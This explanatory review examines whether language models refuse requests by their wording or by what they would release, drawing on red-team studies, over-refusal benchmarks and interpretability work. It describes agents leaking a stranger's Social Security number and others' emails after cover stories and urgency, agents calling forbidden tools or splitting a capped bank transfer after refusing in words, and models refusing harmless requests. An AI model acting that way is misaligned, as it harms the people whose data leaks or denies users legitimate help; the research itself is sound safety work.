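# Do AI Models Refuse the Wording of a Request or the Information It Would Release?

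## What does it mean to judge a request by its wording?

Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to refuse some requests. The decision to refuse can depend on the words the user chose, on what those words suggest about the user's purpose, or on the information the model would release by complying. The basis for the decision usually matters little, because requests for dangerous things tend to sound dangerous. It matters when an ordinary document contains a secret, because a model may refuse a direct request for the secret but reveal it when asked for the document.

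Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) describe a case of this kind in *Agents of Chaos*. In February 2026 they ran six AI agents, language models that act through tools such as email and files. The agents had their own email accounts, access to the chat platform Discord, and a memory that lasted from one conversation to the next. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers tried to make them misbehave. Each agent had an owner, who had set it up and whose affairs it handled. Everyone else was a non-owner, who could write to the agent but had no authority over it.

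For their third case study, the team created an agent named Jarvis with a fictional owner, Danny, and planted private facts in Danny's mailbox. A thread about a refund for returned shoes contained his bank account number and Social Security number (SSN), and a letter to a friend mentioned that he was pre-diabetic. According to the case summary, the agent refused a direct request for "the SSN in the email" but then disclosed the SSN, bank account and medical details when asked to forward the full email.

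The detailed account in the same paper is different. A non-owner introduces himself with an invented project, mentions Danny by name, cites a deadline and asks for a list of all emails from a twelve-hour window. Jarvis lists six. The non-owner then asks for the body and a summary of each, and one of the returned records contains the Social Security number and the account number. The account does not describe him asking for the Social Security number itself and being refused. The only refusal over a Social Security number came earlier, when the researchers were filling the mailbox. Jarvis declined to send details such as the number by email, so the researchers sent them by hand. The health details were in the letter to the friend, which turned up only when the non-owner had Jarvis check its list for omissions. The account does not state that Jarvis returned the letter's text.

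The leak of the two numbers is well documented, but the sequence of a refusal followed by a disclosure to the same person is less so. Neither the summary nor the detailed account supports the claim that changing one verb was enough to get the information. In the summary, the two requests were for different things, one for a number and the other for a whole email. In the detailed account, a cover story, a deadline and an innocent-looking list came before the leak.

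The Social Security number was not in the message Jarvis was summarising, which was a short reply from the shop confirming that it was processing the request. Jarvis added the number when it filled in context from earlier in the thread. Even a careful check of the non-owner's words would not have found it.

The second case study has a clearer record, because Shapira and colleagues print the conversation. Some of the same researcher's emails to the agent, Ash, had been lost through a technical fault. He blamed Ash, which apologised, and he worded each request that followed as part of a search for lost mail. He first asked for message numbers and subject lines so that he could pick out his own mail, and Ash listed the four emails he had sent. He then wrote that his colleagues' emails mattered too, and asked for a table of senders and subjects "for all IDs since yesterday". Ash produced a file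 of 124 emails by the paper's count (Ash's own message described it as the last 100), most of which had nothing to do with him. Finally, he complained that the subject lines didn't help and that he was running out of time, and asked for the bodies as well. Ash returned a file with the text of nine emails unrelated to him.

### What the cases can show

Shapira and colleagues set out only to prove that a weakness exists, and a single counterexample is enough for that. They state that they did not aim to estimate failure rates, so their cases do not show how often an agent leaks in this way.

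The cases also lack a control condition. To learn whether wording caused a leak, someone would have to give the direct and the roundabout request to the same agent many times, with the same mailbox and history each time, changing only the words. Without that comparison, the urgency, the blame, the cover story or chance could also explain the leak. In another of the team's cases, a researcher asked two agents, Doug and Mira, both running on Claude Opus 4.6, to move a file. Doug refused and Mira complied. Their different memories may explain this, but if the same request can get both answers, a refusal followed by compliance is weak evidence that the rewording caused the change.

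Shapira and colleagues instead put much of the blame on their agents' lack of a reliable representation of whom they served and what they owed to each party. As a result, they argue, the agents tended to satisfy whoever spoke most urgently or most recently. On this reading, Jarvis went wrong by never settling whether the man asking had any right to Danny's mail. The agents' setup made the mistake easier. In the web version of their paper, the researchers add that they did not follow the security recommendations of OpenClaw, the open-source framework the agents ran on. Those recommendations warn against giving untrusted people direct access to an agent over channels such as Discord.

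Some refusals in the study did not change when the request was reworded. One researcher asked an agent to send an email with a forged sender address, presenting the task as a technical challenge, an experiment and a harmless exercise. The agent refused every version. Jarvis, which had already disclosed the mailbox's contents to a non-owner, refused to alter the bank account number in the stored emails, although the same person argued at length that it had the technical means. One possible reason is that forging a sender or editing a record is recognisable however it is described, while a request for recent emails doesn't show what they contain.

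Still, the general pattern the team observed fits the idea that agents judge requests by how they look. The agents carried out most requests from people who were not their owners, as long as the requests did not look harmful. In one exchange, the agent Doug grew suspicious of a request to arrange a meeting with its owner and refused it, but disclosed the owner's private email address in the process.

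### How refusal training works

Refusal training teaches a model to decline some requests by showing it examples of refusals or rewarding it for refusing. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the form OpenAI previously used, which treats safety as a yes-or-no question about the prompt, the text the user sends. The model should comply in full if the prompt is safe and refuse otherwise.

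The training has two stages. In the first, supervised fine-tuning, developers give the model prompts paired with the replies it should produce, and adjust its parameters to make such replies more likely. For OpenAI's o1 and o3 models, a model wrote these example replies from prompts that included the company's safety policy and an instruction to decide whether to comply or refuse. A judge model with access to the policy filtered out unsafe answers. The developers then removed the policy from the prompts before training on the examples, so that the model being trained would learn to apply the policy without seeing it. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies and receives a reward that depends on whether it refused correctly.

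Both stages train the model to sort prompts. Under OpenAI's earlier policy on illicit behaviour, as Yuan and colleagues recount it, a model was to refuse any request for advice or instructions for wrongdoing, and any prompt that too closely resembled one. That resemblance is at least partly a matter of wording. But the model is rewarded for sorting correctly, so it may learn to use any cue that sorts the training prompts well, including a fair estimate of how harmful the answer would be. Yuan and colleagues are also arguing for a replacement, which gives them a reason to emphasise the older method's weaknesses. Experiments are needed to establish whether models do rely on wording.

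Refusal training developed around chat, where a model can release information only through its reply. An agent can also release information through its actions. Shapira and colleagues use "agent" to mean a system built on a language model that can plan and take actions towards a goal over multiple iterations. The agent takes each action through a tool call, a structured command containing a tool's name and arguments. To send an email, for instance, the model writes a call that names the email tool and supplies a recipient, a subject and a body. Ordinary software carries out the command and returns the result to the model as text, and the model decides on the next step. If the body contains a Social Security number, the number leaves the system even if the model's reply in the chat is only "Done".

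*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that when Anthropic trained its Claude 4 models, nearly all of the environments it used to teach harmlessness were chats without any tool calls. Anthropic has since added tool definitions to these environments.

### Wording, intent and release

A model can refuse a request because of its wording, meaning its vocabulary, tone and similarity to requests the model has learned to decline. "Give me the Social Security number" and "send me that email" are worded differently, but both would release the number if the email contains it.

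A model can also respond to the intent that the wording suggests. It has no access to the user's purpose and has to guess it from text the user controls. This is hard even for a system built to do it. Yuan and colleagues had a model label prompts as benign, malicious or dual-use. A dual-use request looks legitimate, but a sufficiently detailed answer could serve harmful ends. They acknowledge that intent is somewhat subjective and that their classifier labeled some arguably dual-use prompts as malicious. Ash and Jarvis faced the opposite difficulty, because a researcher with a deadline and missing mail shows every sign of having a harmless purpose.

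A refusal can also be based on the release, meaning the information that leaves the system in a reply, file, message or tool call, and who receives it. The recipient matters because the same email is routine when it goes to Danny and a breach when it goes to a stranger. A later section covers contextual integrity, a theory of what makes the difference. A criterion for refusal is request-based if it depends on the wording and apparent intent of the request, and outcome-based if it depends on what the response would release and to whom.

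Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which sets out how the company's models should behave, covers the wording of a request, the intent behind it and the information an answer would release. Anthropic considers it a mistake for Claude to judge a request harmful because of its "superficial features". It wants Claude to refuse to help anyone who has clearly shown an intention to harm others. It also wants Claude to withhold content that would give real help to someone seeking to cause mass deaths, even when the person asking probably has a legitimate reason, such as vaccine research.

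Crossing the wording of a request with the harm of its release gives four situations, here with a mailbox like Danny's:

| | Harmful release | Harmless release |
|---|---|---|
| **Suspicious wording** | A stranger asks for the Social Security number in an email. The agent should refuse. | The owner asks which of his emails contain his Social Security number, so that he can delete them. A refusal here is over-refusal. |
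| **Ordinary wording** | A stranger asks for the text of recent emails, one of which contains the number. Compliance here is leakage. | The owner asks for a summary of today's mail. The agent should comply. |

An agent that judges requests only by their wording and one that judges them by the information they would release both handle the stranger's blunt request and the owner's summary correctly. Both would also get full marks on a test made up of blatant requests and innocent ones. Only over-refusal and leakage distinguish the two agents, so a test of what a model responds to needs requests that sound worse or better than they are.

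The table also shows why stricter rules about wording are a poor way to prevent leaks. To block its owner's enemies based on their wording, Ash would have to refuse requests for lists of emails, and listing emails is much of what a mail assistant is for. Anthropic warns against such over-refusal, saying that a model becomes more annoying and less useful when it cites unlikely harms or assumes bad intent unnecessarily.

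However, the agent needs more information to judge the release. It has to know what an email contains and who will read it before it can decide whether to send it. Many organisations use software that scans outgoing data for sensitive patterns, which can find the digits of a Social Security number but cannot always tell whether the recipient should have them. Jarvis's refusal during the setup shows this difficulty. It could count as over-refusal, because Danny may send his own number to anyone he likes. But the shop wanted the number before it would refund a pair of shoes, and a careful human assistant might well have suspected fraud.

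## Does safety training make models react to wording?

### How wording becomes a cue

Refusal training rewards a model for refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, whatever cue it uses to tell them apart. Wording is a good cue because most harmful training requests ask openly for something harmful, and most harmless ones sound harmless.

Suppose a safety training set contains 1,000 harmful requests, all openly worded, and 1,000 harmless requests in ordinary language. A model that refuses whatever sounds dangerous would give the same 2,000 responses as a model that refuses whatever would release something dangerous. Both would earn the same reward, so which rule a model learns depends on which is easier to learn. Noticing the word "bomb" is usually easier than predicting what a stranger could do with an answer. If 50 of the harmful requests were reworded to sound innocent, the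 model that goes by wording would get those 50 wrong, or 2.5% of the set, and only those errors would push it to change. Adding 10,000 more requests of the original kinds would shrink that share to about 0.4%.

In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue that even the harmless parts of a harmful request can become cues for refusal. A request for help making a fake testimonial video, for example, includes the phrases "can you help me" and "create a video". To test this, the team had GPT-4o remove the harmful content from harmful training requests. They then trained a version of Meta's Llama 3 that rarely refused, using harmful requests paired with refusals and harmless ones paired with answers. Training raised the model's refusal rate on the stripped requests from 3.6% to 71.4%. The rate fell as the team paraphrased the requests further from the originals, down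 to 45.4% for the loosest paraphrases. Harm cannot explain the difference, because all of these requests were harmless.

The training was crude, though. When the harmless examples came from Alpaca, a general collection of about 22,000 instructions, the trained model refused 96% of arithmetic word problems, which suggests that it was refusing almost everything. In a second, more informative experiment, Xue and colleagues replaced Alpaca with 248 harmless requests built from the stripped ones. Refusals of arithmetic problems fell to 1%, and refusals of harmless requests that sound harmful fell from 99.9% to 59.2%. On one benchmark of harmful requests, the share that got past the model rose from 1.4% to 8.0%. The 248 examples, which shared the harmful requests' phrasing but not their harm, reduced over-refusal more than thousands of unrelated ones did, as we would expect from the argument above.

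### The same information in two phrasings

Yuan and colleagues illustrate the problem with two prompts to o3, an OpenAI model with refusal training. Both ask for the same specifications for setting off a pyrotechnic charge remotely. The first reads like an engineering problem, while the second begins by asking the model to explain how to do it. o3 answered the first in full, with calculated values and a list of components, and refused the second in one sentence.

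The researchers also quote parts of o3's reasoning. On the first prompt, o3 described the task as a technical calculation and started planning the answer. On the second, it identified the request as instructions for using an explosive or incendiary device, recalled a rule about weapons and concluded that it had to refuse. o3 could evidently connect this information with weapons, but in these excerpts it did so only for the second prompt. The wording may have determined whether o3 considered at all what information its answer would release.

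Yuan and colleagues chose this one pair to illustrate a point, and they don't report how often o3 would give each response if asked repeatedly. The prompts also differ slightly in content, because the first fixes some quantities that the second leaves open. But o3 answered the first prompt, which is the more specific of the two. OpenAI addressed the problem by training later models on the safety of their answers.

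### Harmless requests that sound harmful

Researchers have much more data on over-refusal, because they can test it without asking for anything dangerous. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) describes XSTest, an early test from 2024 with 250 safe prompts worded like unsafe requests and 200 unsafe prompts. OR-Bench later used automated rewriting to produce 80,000 harmless prompts that seem toxic. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (Kucherenko, Brouchoud et al., 2026) reports that the XSTest team identified over-reliance on particular words as a main cause of false refusals. The two benchmarks showed that chat models of the time refused many harmless requests, but testing finished models could not show how training had caused these refusals.

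Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, changed the training itself. They noticed that refusals in safety datasets usually consist of a stock statement, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", followed by a rationale that explains what is wrong. They took models with no previous chat training and trained each on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 safety examples. The harmful requests were the same each time, and only the form of the refusals changed. For Llama 3.1 8B the results were as follows, with XSTest and OKTest measuring answers to harmless requests that sound harmful, and AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct measuring compliance with harmful ones:

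| Content of the refusal examples | XSTest, safe prompts answered | OKTest, answered | AdvBench, complied | MaliciousInstruct, complied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock statement and rationale | 39% | 41% | 2% | 2% |
| Stock statement only | 48% | 44% | 3% | 2% |
| Rationale only | 71% | 60% | 2% | 6% |
| Rationale that names the requested action | 80% | 72% | 4% | 5% |

Dropping the stock apology greatly reduced over-refusal and made the model only slightly less safe. But the refusing words were only part of the problem. When Kim and Kim put "Thank you for asking!" in front of every rationale, the model answered only 44% of the safe XSTest prompts, nearly as few as with the apology. Any fixed opening seems to give the model one easy response to attach to superficial cues.

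They also tried to make models refuse requests containing a chosen word. In five versions of the training set, the stock statement appeared only in the roughly 51 responses to requests containing one keyword, such as "shoot" or "steal". They then tested each model on 50 harmless requests per keyword. Compliance with "shoot" requests fell from 88% to 72% when "shoot" was the chosen word, and compliance with "steal" requests fell from 64% to 52% when "steal" was. The drop for "kill", from 82% to 76%, was only three requests. "Money" had the largest drop, from 60% to 36%, but compliance with "money" requests also fell to 42% in the four models trained on other keywords, so only six points of the drop are specific to the word. Limiting the stock statement to a few dozen refusals can therefore make a model modestly more likely to refuse harmless requests containing a particular word.

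Other researchers have kept the task the same and changed the rest of the prompt. Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (*No for Some, Yes for Others*, 2025) gave 16 open models three harmless tasks: deciding whether one sentence follows from another, rating politeness and rating offensiveness. They combined these tasks with 15 personas, which described a person by gender, race, religion or disability, and with nine paraphrases of the instruction. They sampled ten random combinations for each text because testing them all would have taken too long.

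With personas, the models refused on average 1.4% of the inference tasks, 5.6% of the politeness ratings and 14.7% of the offensiveness ratings. The rates varied widely between models. Llama 2 13B refused 87.4% of the offensiveness ratings, while the later Llama 3.2 3B refused 0.1%. Gemma 2 9B refused 13.2% with a persona and almost none without one. Refusal rates also varied by persona, averaging 14.7% for a Black persona and 4.2% for an able-bodied one. Personas and paraphrases mattered less in more capable models, and Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues conclude that earlier work had overestimated the effect of personas relative to the choice of model and task. Their count also includes replies in which a model says that, as an AI, it has no opinions, so some of the refusals may have little to do with safety.

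Some newer small models still show the effect. Kucherenko and colleagues asked four of them to extract key information from 1,652 paragraphs of Swiss criminal judgments. In half of the runs, they added a statement that the user was legal counsel at a national supreme court. With the same English paragraphs and the same task, the statement raised Llama 3.1 8B's refusal rate from 18.8% to 69.0%. The rate for the Swiss model Apertus rose from 1.4% to 3.9%, and Gemma 4 and Qwen 3 hardly refused with or without the statement. On OR-Bench prompts, the statement significantly raised refusals in every model except Qwen 3. For Gemma and Apertus, it caused more refusals than a prefix telling the model that the usual restrictions did not apply.

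In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) found that models refused cybersecurity requests more often when the prompts mentioned authorisation. They analysed 2,390 prompts that students had sent to three models from 2024 while defending computer systems in a competition. The models refused 21.8% of prompts that mentioned authorisation, for example by saying that the user was on the defending team, and 11.6% of the rest. When the researchers removed the claims of authorisation but kept the tasks, the first rate fell to 13.7%. They suspect that models have learned to associate such claims with attempts at deception.

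Campbell and colleagues also report that the models refused 30.5% of prompts containing terms such as "exploit" or "payload" and 11.2% of the others. This comparison is weaker evidence about wording, because students who write "payload" may be asking for different things from students who don't. They then tested how well features of a prompt predicted refusal, using a score on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Attack terms and claims of authorisation together scored only 0.57, so the models were not following a simple list of forbidden words. Embeddings, which represent a text's overall meaning as numbers, scored 0.83. But an embedding reflects both the request and its wording, so this score cannot show which of the two the models used.

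### The effect of a single word

The most detailed evidence on individual words comes from Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*. They tested eight open models with up to 27 billion parameters. In one experiment, they added an unrelated harmful-sounding word to the end of each of 130 harmful prompts that all eight models had answered. Refusal rates rose by 10 to 49 percentage points, depending on the model. In another, they replaced one influential word in harmless prompts that a model had refused with a synonym without harmful associations. Refusal rates fell by 3 to 28 points, while replacing an unimportant word changed them by at most 2.

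When Zhang and colleagues made similar substitutions in harmful prompts, refusal fell by 8 to 23 points, but the harmfulness of the responses, as scored by a separate model, rose by at most 0.04. Many of the refusals must have been replaced by answers containing little useful information, so a fall in refusals can overstate how much more a model releases. In a quarter of the harmful prompts, the team could not replace words such as "bomb" with a harmless-sounding synonym that kept the meaning. Such a word is also the most direct statement of the content, so it is reasonable for a model to react to it.

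These results show that wording affects refusal in the models tested, but they don't show that safety training is the cause. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and propose measuring sensitivity to wording at successive stages of training. So far, the evidence that training plays a causal role comes from experiments, such as those by Kim and Kim and by Xue and colleagues, that used small models and small datasets.

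### Over-refusal in recent models

The largest commercial models now refuse very few harmless requests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports refusal rates for harmless requests on sensitive subjects in 16 policy areas and seven languages. Without a system prompt (the standing instructions that set up a product), Fable 5.1 refused none of them, Claude Opus 5 refused 0.09% and Claude Sonnet 5 refused 0.59%. In the claude.ai app, the rates were 0.34%, 0.47% and 1.54%. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, avoids unnecessary refusals better than GPT-5.6 Sol did. However, Anthropic found that on cybersecurity tasks in Claude Code, its coding tool, Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones.

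Anthropic measured its rates without the classifiers that screen requests and answers in production. Those classifiers can block requests that the model itself would have answered. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the testing company Vals AI found that the system refused nearly 100% of its biology and cybersecurity questions, as DeepLearning.AI reported in *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. Anthropic says Fable 5.1's classifiers cause fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch but still block some harmless uses as a precaution.

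A low over-refusal rate is also weak evidence of how a model handles requests whose answers would do harm. On a companion set of harmful requests, Fable 5.1 without a system prompt gave harmless responses 94.67% of the time, the lowest rate of the five models compared. Most of the gap between it and Opus 5 came from requests about illegal drugs. Anthropic found that the model tended to refuse the explicit request but then give related practical details. In one case it declined to state an injection dose, then described how to make an injection safer. Although Anthropic grades such answers strictly and many of them discouraged drug use, the model still supplied information close to what it had withheld.

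### Recognising harm without refusing

A model that answers a harmful request may have failed to detect the harm, or detected it and answered anyway. Researchers have tried to distinguish these cases by examining activations, the numbers a model computes internally for each token (a piece of text). The activations at one point in the model form a vector, which has a length and a direction.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, averaged the activations for 128 harmful instructions and subtracted the average for 128 harmless ones. They repeated this at many points in the model and kept the difference vector that best controlled refusal. To remove this direction from an activation vector **x**, they subtracted the part of **x** that points along it:

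**x**′ = **x** − **r**(**r** · **x**)

Here **r** is the refusal direction scaled to length 1. Across 13 open chat models, removing the direction sharply reduced refusals of harmful instructions, and adding it made the models refuse harmless ones. One model refused to list the health benefits of yoga, saying it "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

Intervening on one direction can thus switch refusal on or off without changing the request, so whether a model refuses doesn't prove whether it detected harm, even when it gives harm as its reason for refusing. The experiment doesn't show what normally activates the direction, because the harmful instructions came from safety benchmarks and the harmless ones from Alpaca, and the two groups differed in vocabulary as well as in harm.

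Zhang and colleagues removed much of this ambiguity by building a direction from single words. They added either a harmful-sounding word, such as "bomb", or a neutral word of similar length, such as "garden", to the same prompt and compared the activations. Different harmful words mostly shifted the activations the same way. Adding that shift made all eight models refuse more, and subtracting it made them refuse less. Words that contribute nothing to a request can therefore change the internal signal that controls refusal.

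Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found that models have a signal for harmfulness separate from the one for refusal. They compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last token of the whole prompt, which includes the formatting markers after the instruction. At the end of the instruction, harmful instructions that the model had accepted resembled other harmful instructions, and harmless instructions that it had refused resembled other harmless ones. At the end of the prompt, the activations grouped by whether the model refused. The directions for harmfulness and refusal have little in common. They report a cosine similarity of about 0.1 between them in Llama 2, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated.

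To check that the first signal represents harm, Zhao and colleagues asked models whether a prompt could cause harm, with "Certainly" or "No" as the possible answers. Pushing the activations for a harmless prompt along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while pushing them along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". They also found that some jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, suppressed the refusal signal while the harmfulness signal stayed high, so the model answered a request it still represented as harmful. A later training method, *HARC* (2026), is meant to prevent this by linking the two directions.

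These findings count against the idea that models register only wording. If they did, the harmless instructions that models refused, presumably for sounding harmful, should have resembled harmful ones at both places. But Zhao and colleagues measured the harmfulness of instructions, and harm can also come from something outside the instruction. Nothing in the request Jarvis received for the text of recent emails marked it as harmful, because the Social Security number was in the mailbox.

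### A test that separates wording from release

To measure how much a request's wording and the information it would release each affect refusals, a test has to vary the two independently. The table below does this for the four situations from the previous section, using invented refusal rates.

| | Harmful release | Harmless release | Effect of release |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Suspicious wording** | 95% | 40% | 55 points |
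| **Ordinary wording** | 20% | 2% | 18 points |
| **Effect of wording** | 75 points | 38 points | |

In this imaginary model, suspicious wording raises refusal by 75 points when the release is harmful and by 38 when it is harmless, an average of 56.5. A harmful release raises refusal by 55 points under suspicious wording and by 18 under ordinary wording, an average of 36.5. The model responds to both, but more to wording. The two effects also reinforce each other, since a harmful release raises refusal much more when the wording is suspicious.

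A test made up only of blatant requests and innocent ones would find refusal rates of 95% and 2%. The 93-point difference is the sum of the average effects of wording and release, so the test can't show how much each contributes. The other two kinds of request are needed to separate them. The refusal rate is 40% for harmless requests that sound bad and 20% for harmful requests that sound innocent, and this 20-point difference equals the average effect of wording minus that of release. If the first rate were lower than the second, release would be the stronger influence.

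A tester who chose milder wording or a more dangerous secret would get different numbers, so 56.5 and 36.5 would describe the model's behaviour on that test rather than a fixed property.

Most published tests vary either a request's wording or its harmfulness, but not both. Yuan and colleagues change the wording of requests for harmful information, while Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues and Kucherenko and colleagues change the wording around harmless tasks. XSTest keeps the language similar and changes whether the request is safe. An over-refusal benchmark such as OR-Bench's main set, on its own, covers only harmless requests that sound harmful.

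Zhang and colleagues come closest to a crossed test, because they change words in both harmful and harmless prompts. But the two groups contain different requests, and the researchers selected many of the prompts because models already refused them. Their results show how wording affects refusal within each group, but not how the information released affects refusal when the wording stays fixed.

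That second estimate is hard to get in a chat, because changing the information requested usually means changing the wording. It is easier to get with an agent that has access to files. A tester could send the same message to two copies of a mail assistant, one with a Social Security number in the mailbox and one without, then repeat the comparison with a message that sounds more suspicious.

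## Does a refusal in words carry over to an agent's actions?

Refusal training developed around chat, so a model that has learned to write "I can't help with that" may still make a harmful tool call. If safety training taught models to judge the information they release, they should refuse however it would be released. But if they learned to give a certain kind of reply to a certain kind of message, the refusal could disappear when the expected output is a command.

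### The same request with and without tools

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, tested five open models on 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law. They wrote each request in three versions, called a matched triple here. The first is a chat message to a model without tools. The second gives the model five tools for the field, such as one that retrieves patient records, and asks it to use them. The third adds pressure or a jailbreak-style framing. Each model received 384 harmful triples, half of the total.

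Each of the twenty tools has a rule for flagging calls as unsafe. A rule may fire when a call requests protected health information, leaves out a required approval or sends data to an unapproved address. The rules are ordinary code, so no model has to judge the calls. The rules fired on 1.4% to 3.4% of the harmless requests, depending on the model.

The main measure is conditioned divergence, the share of requests refused in chat whose matched run with tools contains an unsafe call. If *R* is the set of triples the model refused in chat and *U* is the set in which it made an unsafe call with tools, then

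conditioned divergence = |*R* ∩ *U*| / |*R*|

Qwen3 14B, for example, refused 289 of the 384 harmful requests in chat. When given tools, it made an unsafe tool call on about 150 of those 289 requests, or 52%. The table gives the results for all five models. Gupta and colleagues don't state the figures for requests that a model had not refused in chat, but those figures can be calculated from the rates in the paper.

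| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call after a chat refusal (conditioned divergence) | Unsafe call after no chat refusal | Conditioned divergence under pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 75% | 52% | 62% | 66% |
| Mistral 7B | 44% | 29% | 41% | 35% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 23% | 48% | 23% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% | 24% | 11% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 14% | 10% |

A model's refusal in chat partly predicts what it will do with tools. Llama and Gemma made unsafe tool calls about half as often for requests they had refused in chat as for requests they had not. For Qwen, a chat refusal made little difference.

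Command R seems to have scored well mainly because it rarely used tools. It called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. It also called tools on only 40% of harmless requests, compared with 83% for Llama.

Gupta and colleagues also varied the system prompt. Safety reminders lowered conditioned divergence in all five models, including from 25% to 3% in Gemma, 37% to 11% in Llama, 63% to 39% in Qwen and 25% to 23% in Mistral. Compared with a neutral prompt, one that encouraged tool use roughly doubled the rate in Mistral and Command R. In the other three models the rate was somewhat lower, which is hard to explain. Each figure is based on at most 128 requests, so small differences may be noise.

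### The refusal signal inside the models

The team then measured activation along the refusal direction, the direction in a model's activations that Arditi and colleagues used to switch refusal on and off. In four of the five models, activation was lower when the model had tools than in the matching chat. In all five, lower activation predicted unsafe calls, with an AUC between 0.76 and 0.86. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen run with an unsafe call has lower activation than a randomly chosen run without one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

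To test whether the weakened signal causes unsafe calls or only predicts them, Gupta and colleagues reset the activation in each run with tools to its value in the matching chat. If the weakened signal fully explained the unsafe calls, the reset should have stopped them all. It stopped only 13% in Llama, 20% in Mistral, 24% in Qwen and 34% in Command R, but 90% in Gemma. In most of the runs that became safe, the model made no tool call. Of the calls that the models still made, 80% to 96% were unsafe.

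Pushing the activations further along the direction could remove nearly all unsafe calls, but in Mistral and Llama it also removed about nine in ten harmless ones. The signal seems to affect whether a model acts at all much more than which action it chooses.

The direction also probably isn't a refusal signal in every model. The team computed it by comparing harmful requests with harmless ones, but removing it made Qwen and Gemma refuse harmful chat requests more often. Only Command R's direction passed Arditi and colleagues' check that removing a direction leaves ordinary answers largely unchanged.

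### Tools or wording?

The chat and tool prompts in *Behavior Beyond Text* differ in wording as well as in the presence of tools. The chat prompts never mention tools, while the tool prompts ask for them by name. One tool prompt asks whether "the client profile tool" can help the user "quietly see sensitive client details". Some of the divergence could therefore come from phrasing, and Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate its effect from that of the tools.

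Some of the rules also depend on wording. One type is triggered when a call's arguments contain terms such as "evade" or "bypass". A model would break such a rule by copying the user's blunt phrase into a search field, but could pass by running the same search in neutral words.

The study also did not execute any of the calls, so it measures what models tried to do, not what they released. In one printed example, Gemma refused to pull a patient's record without an access request and asked for the patient's ID. In the same turn, it called the record tool with an ID the user had never given. That call would have released something only if the made-up ID belonged to someone.

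In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) largely controlled for wording by keeping the text of each harmful request fixed and changing what surrounded it, one step at a time. They tested eight open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. Telling a model that it was an autonomous agent hardly changed its refusals. Showing it the relevant tools lowered refusal rates in all eight models, by 6 to 39 percentage points, even when the instructions still asked for an answer in prose and did not press the model to use the tools. When the instructions told the model to act, refusal rates were 16 to 84 points lower than in chat. The drop was largest in Llama 3.1 8B, from 94% to 10%, and smallest in Gemma 4 12B, from 94% to 78%.

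This comparison is also imperfect, because the last line of the prompt still differed, asking for prose in one case and tool calls in the other. A judge model scored the chat replies, while software checked the tool calls. But the drop after merely showing the tools is hard to attribute to how the user phrased the request.

Rodríguez and colleagues also found that the models still represented the harm when tools were present. A direction that separated harmful from harmless requests in chat also separated them with tools (AUC between 0.76 and 0.91). But when this signal was equally strong, the models were less likely to refuse with tools than in chat. This fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately.

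*The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) reports a similar result from an experiment with bank transfers. The experiment gave two older open models, Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B, the same prompts and rules with and without tools. The rules capped transfers at $1,000 and forbade splitting a larger sum. Llama never advised breaking the rules when it had no tools, but with tools it broke them or tried to in 12% to 85% of cases, depending on the type of prompt. In one example, a model refused in chat to move $2,000 and then, with tools, sent $1,000 twice. The abstract reports perfect compliance in chat for both models, but the paper's results show that Mistral gave rule-breaking advice in up to 18% of cases for some types of prompt.

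### Refusing and acting in the same run

These experiments compare separate runs, so a model could be consistent within each run. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, looked for refusals and forbidden tool calls in the same run. In February 2026 they used simulated tools and planted personal data to test six models then at or near the frontier, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2. They counted a "GAP" when a model attempted a forbidden call but its final reply refused and contained none of the planted data.

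Even with safety instructions in the system prompt, models refused in words but also attempted a forbidden tool call in 219 of about 4,500 runs, and every model did this at least once. In these runs, the share of refusals accompanied by a forbidden call ranged from 1% for Claude to 31% for DeepSeek V3.2. When the system prompt urged models to call tools proactively, GPT-5.2 attempted a forbidden call in 211 (79%) of the 266 runs in which it refused.

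Half of the requests named the tools to use, and the other half stated only a goal. Under a neutral system prompt, naming the tools made a significant difference only for GPT-5.2, whose safe rate was 10 percentage points lower when the request named them. Naming the tools therefore can't explain most of what Cartagena and Teixeira found.

It is less clear what information these cases would have released. The calls come before the final reply, so a model may fetch a record, see that it is private and decline to pass it on. Under an outcome-based criterion, that can be the right decision, because a model often cannot judge a record's contents without reading it. Cartagena and Teixeira still count the call as a violation, because the agent had no authority to look. *PrivacyPeek* (2026) tests both what agents acquire and what they disclose, and GPT-5.1 showed this pattern of fetching information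 but withholding it. When sensitive items were marked confidential, it fetched them about as often but revealed them less often when questioned. Only 44 of the 1,182 cases had such markings, and most of the other agents did no better on them.

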